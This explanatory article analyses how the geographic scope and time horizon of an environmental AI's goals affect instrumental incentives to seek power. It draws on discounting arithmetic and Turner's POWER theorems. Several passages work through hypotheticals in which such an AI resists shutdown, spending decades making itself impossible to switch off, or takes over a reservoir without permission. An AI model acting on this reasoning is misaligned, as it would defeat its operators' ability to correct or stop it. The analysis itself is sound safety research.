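# How planetary scope and long time horizons affect an environmental AI's incentive to seek power

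## Environmental goals, their extent in space and time, and instrumental incentives

In AI safety, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the ability to achieve goals in general, for example by collecting money and computing hardware, winning influence over people or preventing its own shutdown. Researchers worry about it because a system could have reasons to behave this way even if its designers gave it a harmless goal and never mentioned power. Conservation and climate work is a useful test case because most of its goals are benign and their extent ranges from one pond for a few weeks to the whole planet for as long as anyone can plan.

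Four goals make the comparison concrete.

| | Ends within a year | Lasts a century or more |
|---|---|---|
| **One wetland** | **A.** Clear an invasive plant from the wetland this season | **B.** Keep the wetland's species for 100 years |
| **The whole world** | **C.** Keep worldwide forest loss low this year | **D.** Keep global biodiversity stable indefinitely |

The rows differ in *scope*, the part of the world a goal values. The columns differ in *goal horizon*, how far into the future a goal values outcomes. Writers on AI risk often don't separate the two. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the term "broadly-scoped goals" for goals that apply over long periods, at large scales, across many kinds of task, or in unprecedented situations. Goal D is broad in both space and time, so if an AI pursuing it had strong reasons to seek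 power, nobody could tell from that case alone whether its planetary scope or its horizon of centuries was responsible.

Goals B and C separate extent in space from extent in time. An AI pursuing C has to monitor forests on every continent, but only until the end of the year, so a logging company that postponed its cutting until January would fully satisfy it. An AI pursuing B can ignore the Amazon, but it has to plan for a hundred years of droughts, lawsuits and changes of government.

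Goal horizon also differs from *task horizon*, which measures an AI's ability by the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. An AI that can finish a month of expert work may still place no value on anything that happens after the work is done.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and convergence

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve a final goal. If an AI's final goal is preserving the wetland's species, then securing a water licence is an instrumental goal, and the AI has no reason to keep the licence once the species no longer need it.

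Many different final goals may favour the same instrumental goals. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so by its own measure shutdown is a very bad outcome and it will act to prevent it. It will protect its goal from change for a similar reason. An agent that loves books has reason to block a change that would give it the goal of burning them, because it would then work against everything it now values. The robot will also want more space, time, energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal.

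Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the claim its standard name, the *instrumental convergence* thesis. In his version, some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, but doing so serves many of their goals. The thesis assumes only that an agent can work out what would help it achieve its goals.

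Bostrom's argument about survival begins with an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". Such an agent can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom was mainly considering a hypothetical superintelligence, and he allowed that expansion may often not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot gather resources easily or has rivals of similar strength.

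Three incentives matter most for an environmental AI.

- **Acquiring resources.** For the wetland this might mean pumps, land, a budget, sensors and computing time.
- **Influencing others.** Farmers upstream, the water authority and the voters who fund it all affect whether the wetland survives. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann mention manipulation and coalition-building as ways an AI might get other agents to do what it wants.
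- **Staying in control.** The AI's operators might shut it down, replace it or give it a different goal, and in each case nobody may be left who pursues the original one.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) groups most of these under power. Staying alive preserves an agent's power, and resources and information add to it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and proves theorems about when the best course of action tends to lead towards it. By this definition, money is a form of power because it is useful for so many goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power because most goals become harder to pursue.

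All three incentives exist weakly even for goal A, since an AI clearing weeds needs herbicide, a permit from the landowner and enough running time to finish. The question is how much the incentives grow as a goal covers more time or a larger area. An incentive exists whenever something would help with a goal, but a system may not notice it or may have other goals that outweigh it.

### Markov decision processes and the discount factor

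The formal work on power-seeking mostly uses a model called the *Markov decision process*. As Bista (2026) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on training AI systems through trial and reward, the world is in some *state* at each step, and the agent chooses an *action*. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores what happened. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward on average over time.

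For the wetland, the state could record the water level, the area under the invasive plant, the species present and the money left. The actions could be to spray, pull, flood or wait. "Markov" means that the current state is assumed to contain everything relevant to predicting the next one. If the plant's seeds lie dormant in the mud and the state leaves them out, this assumption fails, and the agent will be solving a different problem from the one its designers intended. The model can also include shutdown, as a state the agent cannot leave.

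The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, it tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Each further step multiplies the weight by γ again. With γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, and the agent chooses whatever gives the highest reward at the next step. This is the extreme case of a *myopic agent*, one that gives no weight to anything after the current step or episode. When γ is close to 1, the weights shrink slowly, so rewards in the distant future still have substantial weight.

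The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. It is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … of the weights the agent gives to each step. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore values a reward of 1 per step, for ever, at 10 in total, the same as ten undiscounted rewards of 1.

| γ | Weight on a reward 10 steps after the next one | Weight on a reward 100 steps after the next one | Effective horizon |
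|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 step |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100 steps |

The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps, but more than a third of the total weight lies beyond that point. Small changes in γ also affect the horizon far more when γ is near 1. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) compares agents with γ of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, whose effective horizons are about 33, 50 and 100 steps. For this reason, the paper uses the horizon instead of γ to predict how training will go.

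How long a step lasts is a separate choice, and it strongly affects how far ahead an AI with an environmental goal looks. An AI with γ = 0.99 that acts once a day has an effective horizon of 100 days, which is about right for goal A, and it gives a reward one year away only about 2.5 per cent of the weight it gives the next one. If the same AI acts once a year, its effective horizon is a century. To look a century ahead while acting daily, it would need a horizon of about 36,500 steps and a γ of roughly 0.99997. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026), which addresses a problem on a very different scale, fixes the horizon in physical time and then derives γ from the length of the step. The paper also explains that looking far ahead makes learning harder, because more actions could have contributed to a good result.

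Besides discounting, a designer can bound a goal in time by giving the task an end date, after which the agent receives no reward. Goals A, B and C all have end dates, though B's is a hundred years away. Goal D has none, so a modeller would have to give it a γ very close to 1 or score it by its long-run average reward.

None of these settings guarantees how far into the future the finished system's goals will extend. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that goals learned on short tasks may carry over to much longer ones, partly because "follow instructions" is a simpler goal to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". On this argument, an AI given a short-term environmental goal might pursue a longer-term one.

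### Keeping something and finishing something

Another difference is that Goal A requires a result only once, while Goal B is a *maintenance goal*, a goal of keeping something in a given condition. In a Markov decision process, Goal A might be represented by a single reward on the day the last stem is removed, and Goal B by a reward for every year in which the species are still present.

The difference affects how long the instrumental goals last. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann add that survival is then useful only until the coffee is fetched. Similarly, an AI that has cleared the weeds has little further use for its permit or its budget. With a maintenance goal, such as protecting a wetland, the instrumental goals last until the horizon. A developer could drain the wetland in the hundredth year,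 after ninety-nine good ones, and the AI could object only if it were still running.

Maintenance goals tend to have long horizons, but they can also be short. "Keep the plant out of the wetland until the end of September" is a maintenance goal that lasts one season, and goal C is another short one. Comparing A with B therefore mixes two changes. Comparing C with D isolates the effect of time better, because both are worldwide maintenance goals that differ mainly in duration.

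### Scope and reach

An agent's *reach* is the part of the world where it can act, and this may be much larger than the scope of its goal. An AI that manages one wetland through an internet connection can write to ministers, buy and sell shares, or rent computers on another continent, though its goal gives no value to any place outside the wetland.

Bostrom used this gap in an argument about a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It could still find a use for resources from the rest of the cosmos, he wrote, either to calculate better ways of running the planet or to build stronger defences around it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the same distinction into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions and let the agent's total utility be the sum of a separate utility for each region:

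U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ has the same value whatever happens there. In the model, regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources. An action in one region can produce resources that make new actions possible in another. Anything the agent does in a region it is indifferent to is therefore purely instrumental. Under goal B, the agent is indifferent to every region except the wetland, including the ones where people live.

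The model assumes that regions are otherwise independent, though the paper acknowledges that real physics is continuous. This is a major limitation for environmental goals, since water, air and animals cross the boundaries of any region a goal might cover.

### Why environmental goals tend to be long and wide

Plenty of environmental work resembles goal A. But the outcomes people most want from it, a stable climate and the survival of the world's species, are hard to express as local or short-term goals, for physical and biological reasons. Part of the carbon dioxide that people emit this year will still be warming the planet in a thousand years. After past mass extinctions, biodiversity took millions of years to recover.

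Some changes also do not reverse when their cause goes away. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, review research on *tipping points*, thresholds beyond which a small disturbance can set off a large and often irreversible shift. The Amazon rainforest, home to more than a tenth of the biodiversity on land, may have such a threshold, and one study they cite found that between 10 and 47 per cent of the forest could face compounding disturbances by 2050. Distant systems are also connected. In one sequence they describe, melting Arctic sea ice weakens an Atlantic current, which reduces rainfall over South America. The Amazon then dies back, and the carbon it releases adds to warming that may destabilise the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. Researchers often study such cascades with simplified network models, so the size of the risk is less certain than the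 existence of the links.

The wetland's manager could therefore do everything right on site and still lose the species to heat or drought with causes thousands of kilometres away. Many of the threats to Goal B come from outside its narrow scope.

### Four views of the incentive

There are four views on how a goal's extent affects the incentive to seek power. The first is that goals covering more space and time strengthen the incentive, because an agent with more to protect for longer has more use for resources, influence and continued control. The second is that narrowing the goal removes most of the incentive, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) suggests that myopic agents are more likely to give up a form of power once they are done with it. The third is that narrowing the goal leaves much of the incentive, since even an agent with a small goal can use extra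 resources to make success more certain. The fourth is that nobody has shown such an incentive for goals of any size, at least in a form strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) defends this view by separating the claim that power would help agents from the claim that they will pursue it.

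## The case that a long horizon strengthens the incentive

Capacity takes time to build and is useful only afterwards, so an agent whose goal extends further into the future has longer to use what it builds. There is also more time in which something could stop it. Both facts suggest that a long goal horizon strengthens the incentive to seek power, and simple calculations show by how much. Turner and colleagues' theorems give more general support, but for a narrower conclusion.

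### Building capacity before using it

Suppose an AI can protect a wetland at a rate of 1 unit a year, starting at once. Alternatively, it can spend n years building capacity, protecting nothing in the meantime, and then protect at a higher rate m. The capacity might be pumps, trained staff, a water licence or influence over the planning authority. If the goal ends after T years, starting at once yields T units and building first yields m(T − n). Building first is better when

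m(T − n) > T, or equivalently T > mn/(m − 1).

If five years of building triples the rate (n = 5, m = 3), the break-even point is 15/2, or 7.5 years. An AI with a five-year goal would gain nothing from building, because the goal would end on the day the capacity was ready. With a ten-year goal it would get 15 units by building first and 10 by starting at once. With a hundred-year goal, such as goal B, it would get 285 instead of 100.

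The longest preparation worth making is proportional to the length of the goal, so short goals still justify quick preparations. If goal A lasts six months, preparation that triples the AI's speed is worthwhile if it takes less than four months. The AI might train volunteers or hire a boat, but it would not spend years buying the land upstream. Long preparation for a small improvement makes sense only when the goal is much longer. For example, five years of work that raises the AI's speed by 10 per cent is worthwhile only if the goal lasts more than 55 years.

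A longer horizon also gives an agent reason to build for longer. Suppose each year of building adds 40% of the original rate, so that five years still triples it. An agent with a T-year goal then does best to stop building after (T − 2.5)/2 years. That is a little under four years for a ten-year goal and almost 49 years for a hundred-year goal, when the AI can protect at about 20 times its original rate.

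A similar condition applies to an agent that discounts an endless future instead of stopping at an end date. Protecting at rate 1 for ever is worth 1/(1−γ). Building first gives a stream m times as large that starts n years later, which is worth mγⁿ/(1−γ). Building is therefore better when

mγⁿ > 1.

With n = 5 and m = 3, γ has to be above about 0.80, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about five years. That horizon is shorter than the 7.5 years in the first calculation because rewards beyond the effective horizon still count.

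### Using a stock while it grows

Most capacity builds up gradually, and an agent can use some of it while the rest grows. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, compare decisions of this kind in biology, economics and machine learning. They derive one rule for all of them, which is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than the agent discounts it.

Their simplest model of a growing stock works as follows. At each step the agent has a stock k and uses an amount x. The rest grows by a factor A, so the next stock is A(k − x). The reward is the logarithm of x, which means that doubling the amount used always adds the same reward, however much the agent was using before. The best policy is to use a fixed share of the stock:

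x = (1 − γ)k, so the next stock is γAk.

The reason is that the last dollar must be worth the same whether the agent uses it now or later. If the agent uses x dollars now, the last one adds 1/x to the reward. If saved, that dollar becomes A dollars at the next step, and each adds 1/x′, where x′ is the amount used then. After discounting by γ, the two values are equal when 1/x = γA/x′, so the amount used must change by a factor of γA at each step. Using a share 1 − γ of the stock each time achieves this. The stock grows only if γA exceeds 1.

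Consider a conservation fund of $1 million that earns 5 per cent a year, so that A = 1.05.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 10 years | 100 years |
| Share spent each year | 10% | 1% |
| Spending in the first year | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Yearly change in the fund (γA) | 0.945 | 1.0395 |
| Fund after 100 years | about $3,500 | about $48 million |

Both agents have the same opportunities and differ only in how much they discount. The fund grows if γ is above 1/1.05, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 21 years. The more patient agent spends less on the wetland in each of the first 25 years and more in every later year.

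The result depends on the logarithmic reward. If the reward were instead proportional to the amount spent, the agent would spend everything at once when γA is below 1. When γA is above 1, an AI with an endless goal would keep enlarging its fund and never protect anything, while one with an end date would invest until the last year and then spend everything.

Growth at 5 per cent for ever is also unrealistic. Tannira and Bettencourt discuss a standard economic model, the Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans model, in which capital wears out and each extra unit produces less than the one before. The agent stops accumulating when the return on one more unit has fallen to the discount rate plus the rate of wear. For example, suppose that k units of capital produce √k a year and that 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year. An agent with a discount rate of 5 per cent stops at 25 units, and one with a rate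 of 1 per cent stops at about 69. As the discount rate approaches zero, the stopping point approaches 100, so in this model a longer horizon makes the agent accumulate more, but only up to a limit.

Urgent needs are another limit. The break-even formula treats a year of protection now and a year later as interchangeable, but a frog species that dies out in the third year of building gains nothing from better protection in the sixth. An AI protecting species would therefore have to maintain some minimum protection while it built. Tannira and Bettencourt model a similar case, in which a person needs a certain amount to live. As consumption falls towards this minimum, the person can hardly save, even with a low discount rate. Similarly, an AI whose budget only just keeps the wetland alive could be unable to invest even with a horizon of centuries.

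Information is another kind of capacity whose benefits take time to outweigh the reward given up to get it. Suppose a known treatment for the invasive plant is worth 0.5 a season. An untried one has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, and a single trial would show whether it works. Running the trial lowers the expected reward that season by 0.4. It also gives a 10 per cent chance of gaining an extra 0.5 in every later season, an average of 0.05 a season. The AI therefore needs more than eight later seasons to gain more than it gives up or, with discounting, a γ above 8/9. An AI with goal A, which ends after one season, has no reason to run the trial.

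### Turnpike theory

Economists found a similar pattern in models of growth and called it *turnpike theory*, after the American word for a toll motorway. A detour to join the motorway is worthwhile on a long drive but not on a short one, and drivers making long journeys share the same road for most of the way even if their destinations differ. Turner and colleagues cite turnpike theory as a precedent for their work.

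In many economic growth models, the best plan for a long period moves quickly to a path of accumulation that is the same for different final targets, stays near it for most of the period, and turns towards its own target only near the end. Planners with different targets therefore act alike in the middle, and do so for a larger share of a longer period. This resembles instrumental convergence, caused partly by the length of the plan. However, accumulation is possible and productive by assumption in these models, so they don't show that an AI managing a wetland would have such a path.

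### Costs that arrive later

An agent with a longer horizon takes account of later costs as well as later benefits. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) illustrate this with two small decision problems in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. In one, the agent can take a reward of 10 at once or a reward of 200 four steps later. It values the later reward at 200γ⁴, where γ is its discount factor, so it prefers to wait if γ is above about 0.47.

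In the other problem, the agent can either take 10 immediately or gain 50 one step later and lose 50 the step after. The second option is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with a lower γ gives the gain too little weight to choose that option, and one with a higher γ gives the loss too much.

Some ways of seeking power resemble the second problem. Suppose an AI could take over a reservoir without permission, but its operators would find out a year later and shut it down. An AI planning only a few months ahead might find this attractive, while one with a hundred-year goal would lose nearly everything it valued. But the long horizon deters the AI only if its operators could still shut it down after the takeover. If the takeover let the AI prevent the shutdown, a long horizon would give it more reason to go ahead.

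Samiei and colleagues also found that agents did best with a longer horizon when rewards were more spread out. They scattered 40 rewards around two points on a grid and trained agents with ten different discount factors to collect them. The best effective horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards lay close together and about 32 when they were widely scattered. A designer who wants an AI to cover more ground may therefore have a practical reason to give it a longer horizon.

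### Risks that add up over time

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the AI's operators switch it off, and that nobody protects the wetland afterwards. The expected number of years of protection over T years is

0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98ᵀ = 49(1 − 0.98ᵀ).

| Length of the goal | Chance that the AI runs throughout | Expected years of protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 0.02 |
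| 100 years | 13% | 57.5 |
| 300 years | 0.2% | 251 |

The yearly risk is the same in every row, but the hundred-year goal loses nearly 2,900 times as much as the one-year goal. This is because a shutdown at some point is more likely over a hundred years, and an early shutdown removes all the years that would have followed.

The larger the loss, the more the AI would give up to remove the risk. It would give up about a week of protection if its goal lasted one year. But with a hundred-year goal, it would still provide more protection overall if it first spent as long as 26 years only on making itself impossible to switch off, even if the 2 per cent risk continued throughout that time.

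These figures depend heavily on what happens after a shutdown. Goal B values the survival of the wetland's species, not the AI's own part in it. If a successor would protect them 90 per cent as well, the expected loss over a century falls from 57.5 years to 5.75. If the successor would protect them equally well, the loss is zero, and if it would do better, the AI has a reason to hand over. The incentive to resist shutdown is strongest when the AI expects that nobody else will pursue its goal, or that its operators will replace it with a system that has a different goal.

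The risk of shutdown also acts like discounting. An AI that cares equally about every year but has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each one gives a reward t years away a weight of 0.98ᵗ, as if γ were 0.98. Tannira and Bettencourt note that reinforcement learning researchers often interpret the discount factor this way, with 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at each step.

A risk the AI cannot change therefore weakens its reasons to invest. For the more patient manager of the conservation fund, with γ = 0.99, a 2 per cent yearly risk of shutdown lowers the combined discount factor to 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97, and the effective horizon from 100 years to about 34. The fund still grows, but by less than 2 per cent a year. With a 5 per cent risk, the manager runs the fund down.

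An agent has a reason to reduce a risk if it can, but no reason to change how much it cares about the future. An AI that removed the 2 per cent risk would restore its effective horizon to 100 years, which would make slower investments worthwhile again. Staying in control and acquiring resources therefore reinforce each other over long periods. The same reasoning applies to droughts and floods, which the AI's designers want it to prevent.

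Uncertainty about the size of the risk makes the distant future count for more. Suppose the AI assigns equal probability to a yearly risk of zero and a yearly risk of 4 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of running for a full century is about 51 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if the risk were known to be 2 per cent, because the AI will certainly survive if the risk is zero. Tannira and Bettencourt derive the general result that, when the risk is uncertain, the effective discount rate falls as the delay gets longer.

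### POWER in a small environment

All these calculations start from a chosen goal and chosen numbers. Turner and colleagues asked more generally what the best course of action in a given environment would look like for most of the goals an agent could have.

They measure power in a Markov decision process with a quantity written POWER. Let V(s) be the largest discounted total that an agent can collect from state s for a given reward function, and let R(s) be the reward for being in s at the start. Then

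POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over many reward functions.

The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor (1−γ)/γ converts the remaining total into an average per step, because the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1. POWER is therefore roughly the reward per step that an agent could expect from a state if it acted optimally, averaged over a wide range of possible goals.

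Their main example is a small environment with a starting point and three ways out. One leads straight to shutdown, which the agent can never leave. The other two lead to separate pairs of rooms, one pair on the left and one on the right. On the left, the agent can stay in only one of the rooms, and must return to it the step after visiting the other. On the right, it can stay in either room. It can never cross between the two sides.

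Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The POWER of shutdown is 1/2, the average of one such number, because the agent has no choice. From a room on the right, the agent can move to whichever room has the higher reward and stay there, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. From the room on the left where it can stay, it can get the higher reward at the next step, but at the step after that it is always back in the same room, with an average reward of 1/2. Its rewards therefore average 2/3 and 1/2 in turn, which gives a POWER of

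(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

Subtracting this from 2/3 gives the gap between the right room and the left room, which is γ/(6(1+γ)). It grows with γ, from zero to a maximum of 1/12. The gap between the right room and shutdown is 1/6 at every γ. The gap between the left room and shutdown is 1/(6(1+γ)), which shrinks as γ rises.

| γ | Right room minus left room | Left room minus shutdown | Right room minus shutdown | Total reward at stake between right room and shutdown |
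|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.088 | 0.167 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.167 | 16.5 |

So even in this tiny environment, a longer horizon can widen a gap in POWER, narrow it or leave it unchanged. Where the gap widens, most of the increase comes while the horizon is still short. Between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the effective horizon grows tenfold, but the gap between the two rooms grows by only about 5 per cent.

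The last column gives the difference in total discounted reward rather than the average per step. This total is γ/(6(1−γ)), which, unlike the average, grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The total matters when seeking power requires a one-off sacrifice of reward. If avoiding shutdown means giving up 1 unit of reward now, the sacrifice isn't worthwhile on average at γ = 0.5, but it is at γ = 0.9, and at γ = 0.99 it would be worth giving up 16 times as much. The same accumulation over time is why a 2 per cent risk was so damaging to a hundred-year goal.

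### What the theorems prove at each discount factor

Some of the results hold at every γ from 0 to 1. In proposition 6.9, Turner and colleagues prove that if one action leaves the agent with all the options another would give it, or exact copies of them, then the first action tends to have at least as much POWER and to be optimal at least as often. The proposition also has conditions on which states the agent can reach, and the small environment meets them.

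The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, then exchanging the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies on the right makes going right strictly better. Each reward function that favours left can therefore be matched with a different one that favours right. The right side also has a second room where the agent can stay, which has no copy on the left, so some reward functions that favour right have no match. "Most" here means that, among all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, at least as many favour right as favour left.

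Because this result covers every γ, it cannot show that the tendency gets stronger as γ rises. It also allows ties, and there is one at γ = 0. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that when actions have deterministic outcomes and all states draw their rewards independently from the same distribution, each action is equally likely to be best for a completely myopic agent. In the small environment, left, right and shutdown are each best for a third of reward functions. The right room still has more POWER than shutdown, but that doesn't affect the choice of an agent that looks only one step ahead.

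Stronger results about shutdown apply to an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, the limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that such an agent tends to end up in whichever part of the environment offers more long-run outcomes (theorem 6.13). So if at least two other stable outcomes are available, the agent tends not to end up in any particular one (corollary 6.14). Shutdown is a single stable outcome that the agent cannot leave, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player has a ghost immediately to the left. Going left leads only to the "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes.

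In the small environment, with the same random rewards but with average reward as the objective, going right is best for about 47 per cent of reward functions, going left for 29 per cent and shutdown for 24 per cent, down from a third. In a larger environment with 1,000 other states where the agent could stay for ever, each as likely as shutdown to be best, shutdown would be best for only about one reward function in a thousand.

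Average reward is an extreme way to score a goal, because it ignores anything temporary. An AI that pursued goal D on this basis would accept a thousand years of neglect for a slight permanent improvement. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on how long each outcome takes to reach. For the same reason, it doesn't automatically apply to an AI that discounts future reward even slightly.

Part of the conclusion still holds when γ is just below 1. Turner and colleagues show that POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. In the thesis, Turner adds that the probability that an action is best also changes continuously with γ if rewards are drawn from a continuous distribution. How close γ has to be depends on the environment, and neither result gives a time horizon in years for a wetland.

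The paper makes a weaker claim about resources. It conjectures but does not prove that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. It also says that it is not yet formally understood when seeking POWER would take power away from others.

### Why longer does not always mean stronger

A long horizon makes reversible losses matter less. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. However long the horizon, the choice between the two states changes total reward by at most one step's reward, because an agent in the wrong state can move to the other. More generally, Turner proves that at γ = 1, all states have the same POWER if the agent can eventually get from any state to any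 other.

A long horizon affects how much an environmental AI's temporary and permanent losses matter. Over a century, losing part of its budget matters little if it can regain the money next year, but permanently losing its ability to act matters more the longer the horizon is. Extinction is also permanent, so a long horizon also gives the AI a strong reason to prevent the loss of species, as its designers intend.

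POWER is also difficult to use as a description of resource accumulation. Turner shows that at γ = 1 an agent cannot expect any action to increase its POWER. If a small fund could eventually become a large one, the agent's present POWER already includes everything the large fund would let it do. At this limit, seeking POWER means avoiding the loss of options, which describes resistance to shutdown much better than the growing fund.

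The action that leads to the most POWER can also change with γ. The thesis describes an environment in which one action leads to more choices at the next step and another leads to more choices in the long run, so short-sighted and far-sighted agents would gain POWER in different ways. The action that leads to more POWER also isn't always the one that most goals favour. In an example from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to a POWER of 2/3, yet north-east is best for two thirds of reward functions.

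The thesis also contains the clearest formal evidence that the horizon matters. Turner says that instrumental convergence exists at a state when some actions are more likely than others to be best. He then considers environments where each action has only one possible outcome and every course of action is best for some reward function. If changing γ could never change which action is best, there would be no instrumental convergence in such an environment. Convergence there depends on choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, as in the break-even formula.

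These results cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues say that the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner and colleagues also count every reassignment of rewards equally, although designers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad and Tarsney raise further objections to using arguments of this kind to predict how real systems will behave.

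Within those limits, the theorems support "longer means stronger" mainly as a comparison between the shortest and longest horizons. In the settings Turner describes, an agent that looks only one step ahead has no general tendency to keep its options open, while an agent that cares only about the endless future tends to avoid shutdown, as do agents with γ close enough to 1. No theorem shows that the tendency rises steadily in between, so none shows that an AI with a hundred-year goal has a stronger incentive than one with a ten-year goal. That claim rests on the arithmetic of investment and accumulated risk, so it depends on how quickly the AI's capacity can grow and on who would look after the wetland if the AI were gone.

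## The case that planetary scope strengthens the incentive

Isolating the effect of area requires comparing goals that last equally long, so the relevant comparisons are A with C and B with D. Neither pair matches perfectly in other respects. C is better compared with "keep the plant out of the wetland until the end of the year", and B with a version of D that ends after a hundred years. These pairs differ in little except area.

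### Stakes that add up across regions

In the additive model of scope, an agent's total score is the sum of what it achieves in each region. Suppose that some form of influence, such as a seat on a regulator's advisory board, would add g to the protection of each of n regions and would cost F in the same units. It is worth having if

ng > F.

With g = 0.05 and F = 1, an AI that cares about one wetland would have to give up 1 to gain 0.05. An AI that cares about a hundred regions would give up the same amount to gain 5, and the break-even point is 20 regions. The number of regions multiplies the gain, just as the number of years does in the break-even formula for building capacity. If the influence covers n regions and lasts T years, the condition becomes nTg > F, so a hundred regions for one year justify as large an F as one region for a hundred years.

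Planetary scope cannot fully replace a long time horizon. In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power against their operators' wishes, Carlsmith lists an adequate time horizon as a precondition, meaning that the AI must care about outcomes far enough ahead to get the power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful. Similarly, if winning over the world's forestry ministries took eighteen months, an AI pursuing goal C would gain nothing by trying.

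The additive argument also requires that the resources needed to gain influence grow more slowly than the area. If those resources equal F × nᵇ, where b describes how fast they grow, the break-even point in the same example changes substantially.

| How the cost grows | b | Regions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 20 |
| Tenfold for a hundred times the area | 0.5 | 400 |
| By a factor of 1.8 for each doubling of the area | about 0.85 | hundreds of millions |
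| In proportion to the area | 1 | no number is enough |

Conservation fieldwork belongs near the bottom of this table. *The large‐scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* analysed 51 eradications, combining 11 large programmes with island eradications from around the world. Total cost was closely correlated with area, and cost per unit area fell as area increased. Cost per unit area is usually estimated to fall by about a tenth each time the area doubles, which gives the factor of 1.8 above and means that 100 times the area costs about 50 times as much.

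Comparisons of this kind can mislead because area appears in both variables when cost per hectare is plotted against hectares. Armsworth, Cantú-Salazar and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem in *Management costs for small protected areas and economies of scale*, a study of 78 small reserves run by the Yorkshire Wildlife Trust. They compared models in which cost was proportional to area with models in which it could grow faster or slower. The more flexible models fitted much better, and an extra hectare cost less to manage in a large reserve than in a small one. These savings may not continue indefinitely, since one patrol vessel may be enough for two small areas but not for an ocean. Ban, a researcher interviewed by MPA News, found that the cost per unit area of Australian marine protected areas generally falls with size but starts to rise again in very large ones.

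These costs are for work on the ground, and the cost of influence may scale differently. Monitoring software costs little more to run on a thousand satellite images than on ten. The cost of political influence is less clear. A worldwide logging ban threatens far more companies than a local one, and if opponents spend in proportion to what they stand to lose, the cost of winning rises with the area and the advantage of scope disappears.

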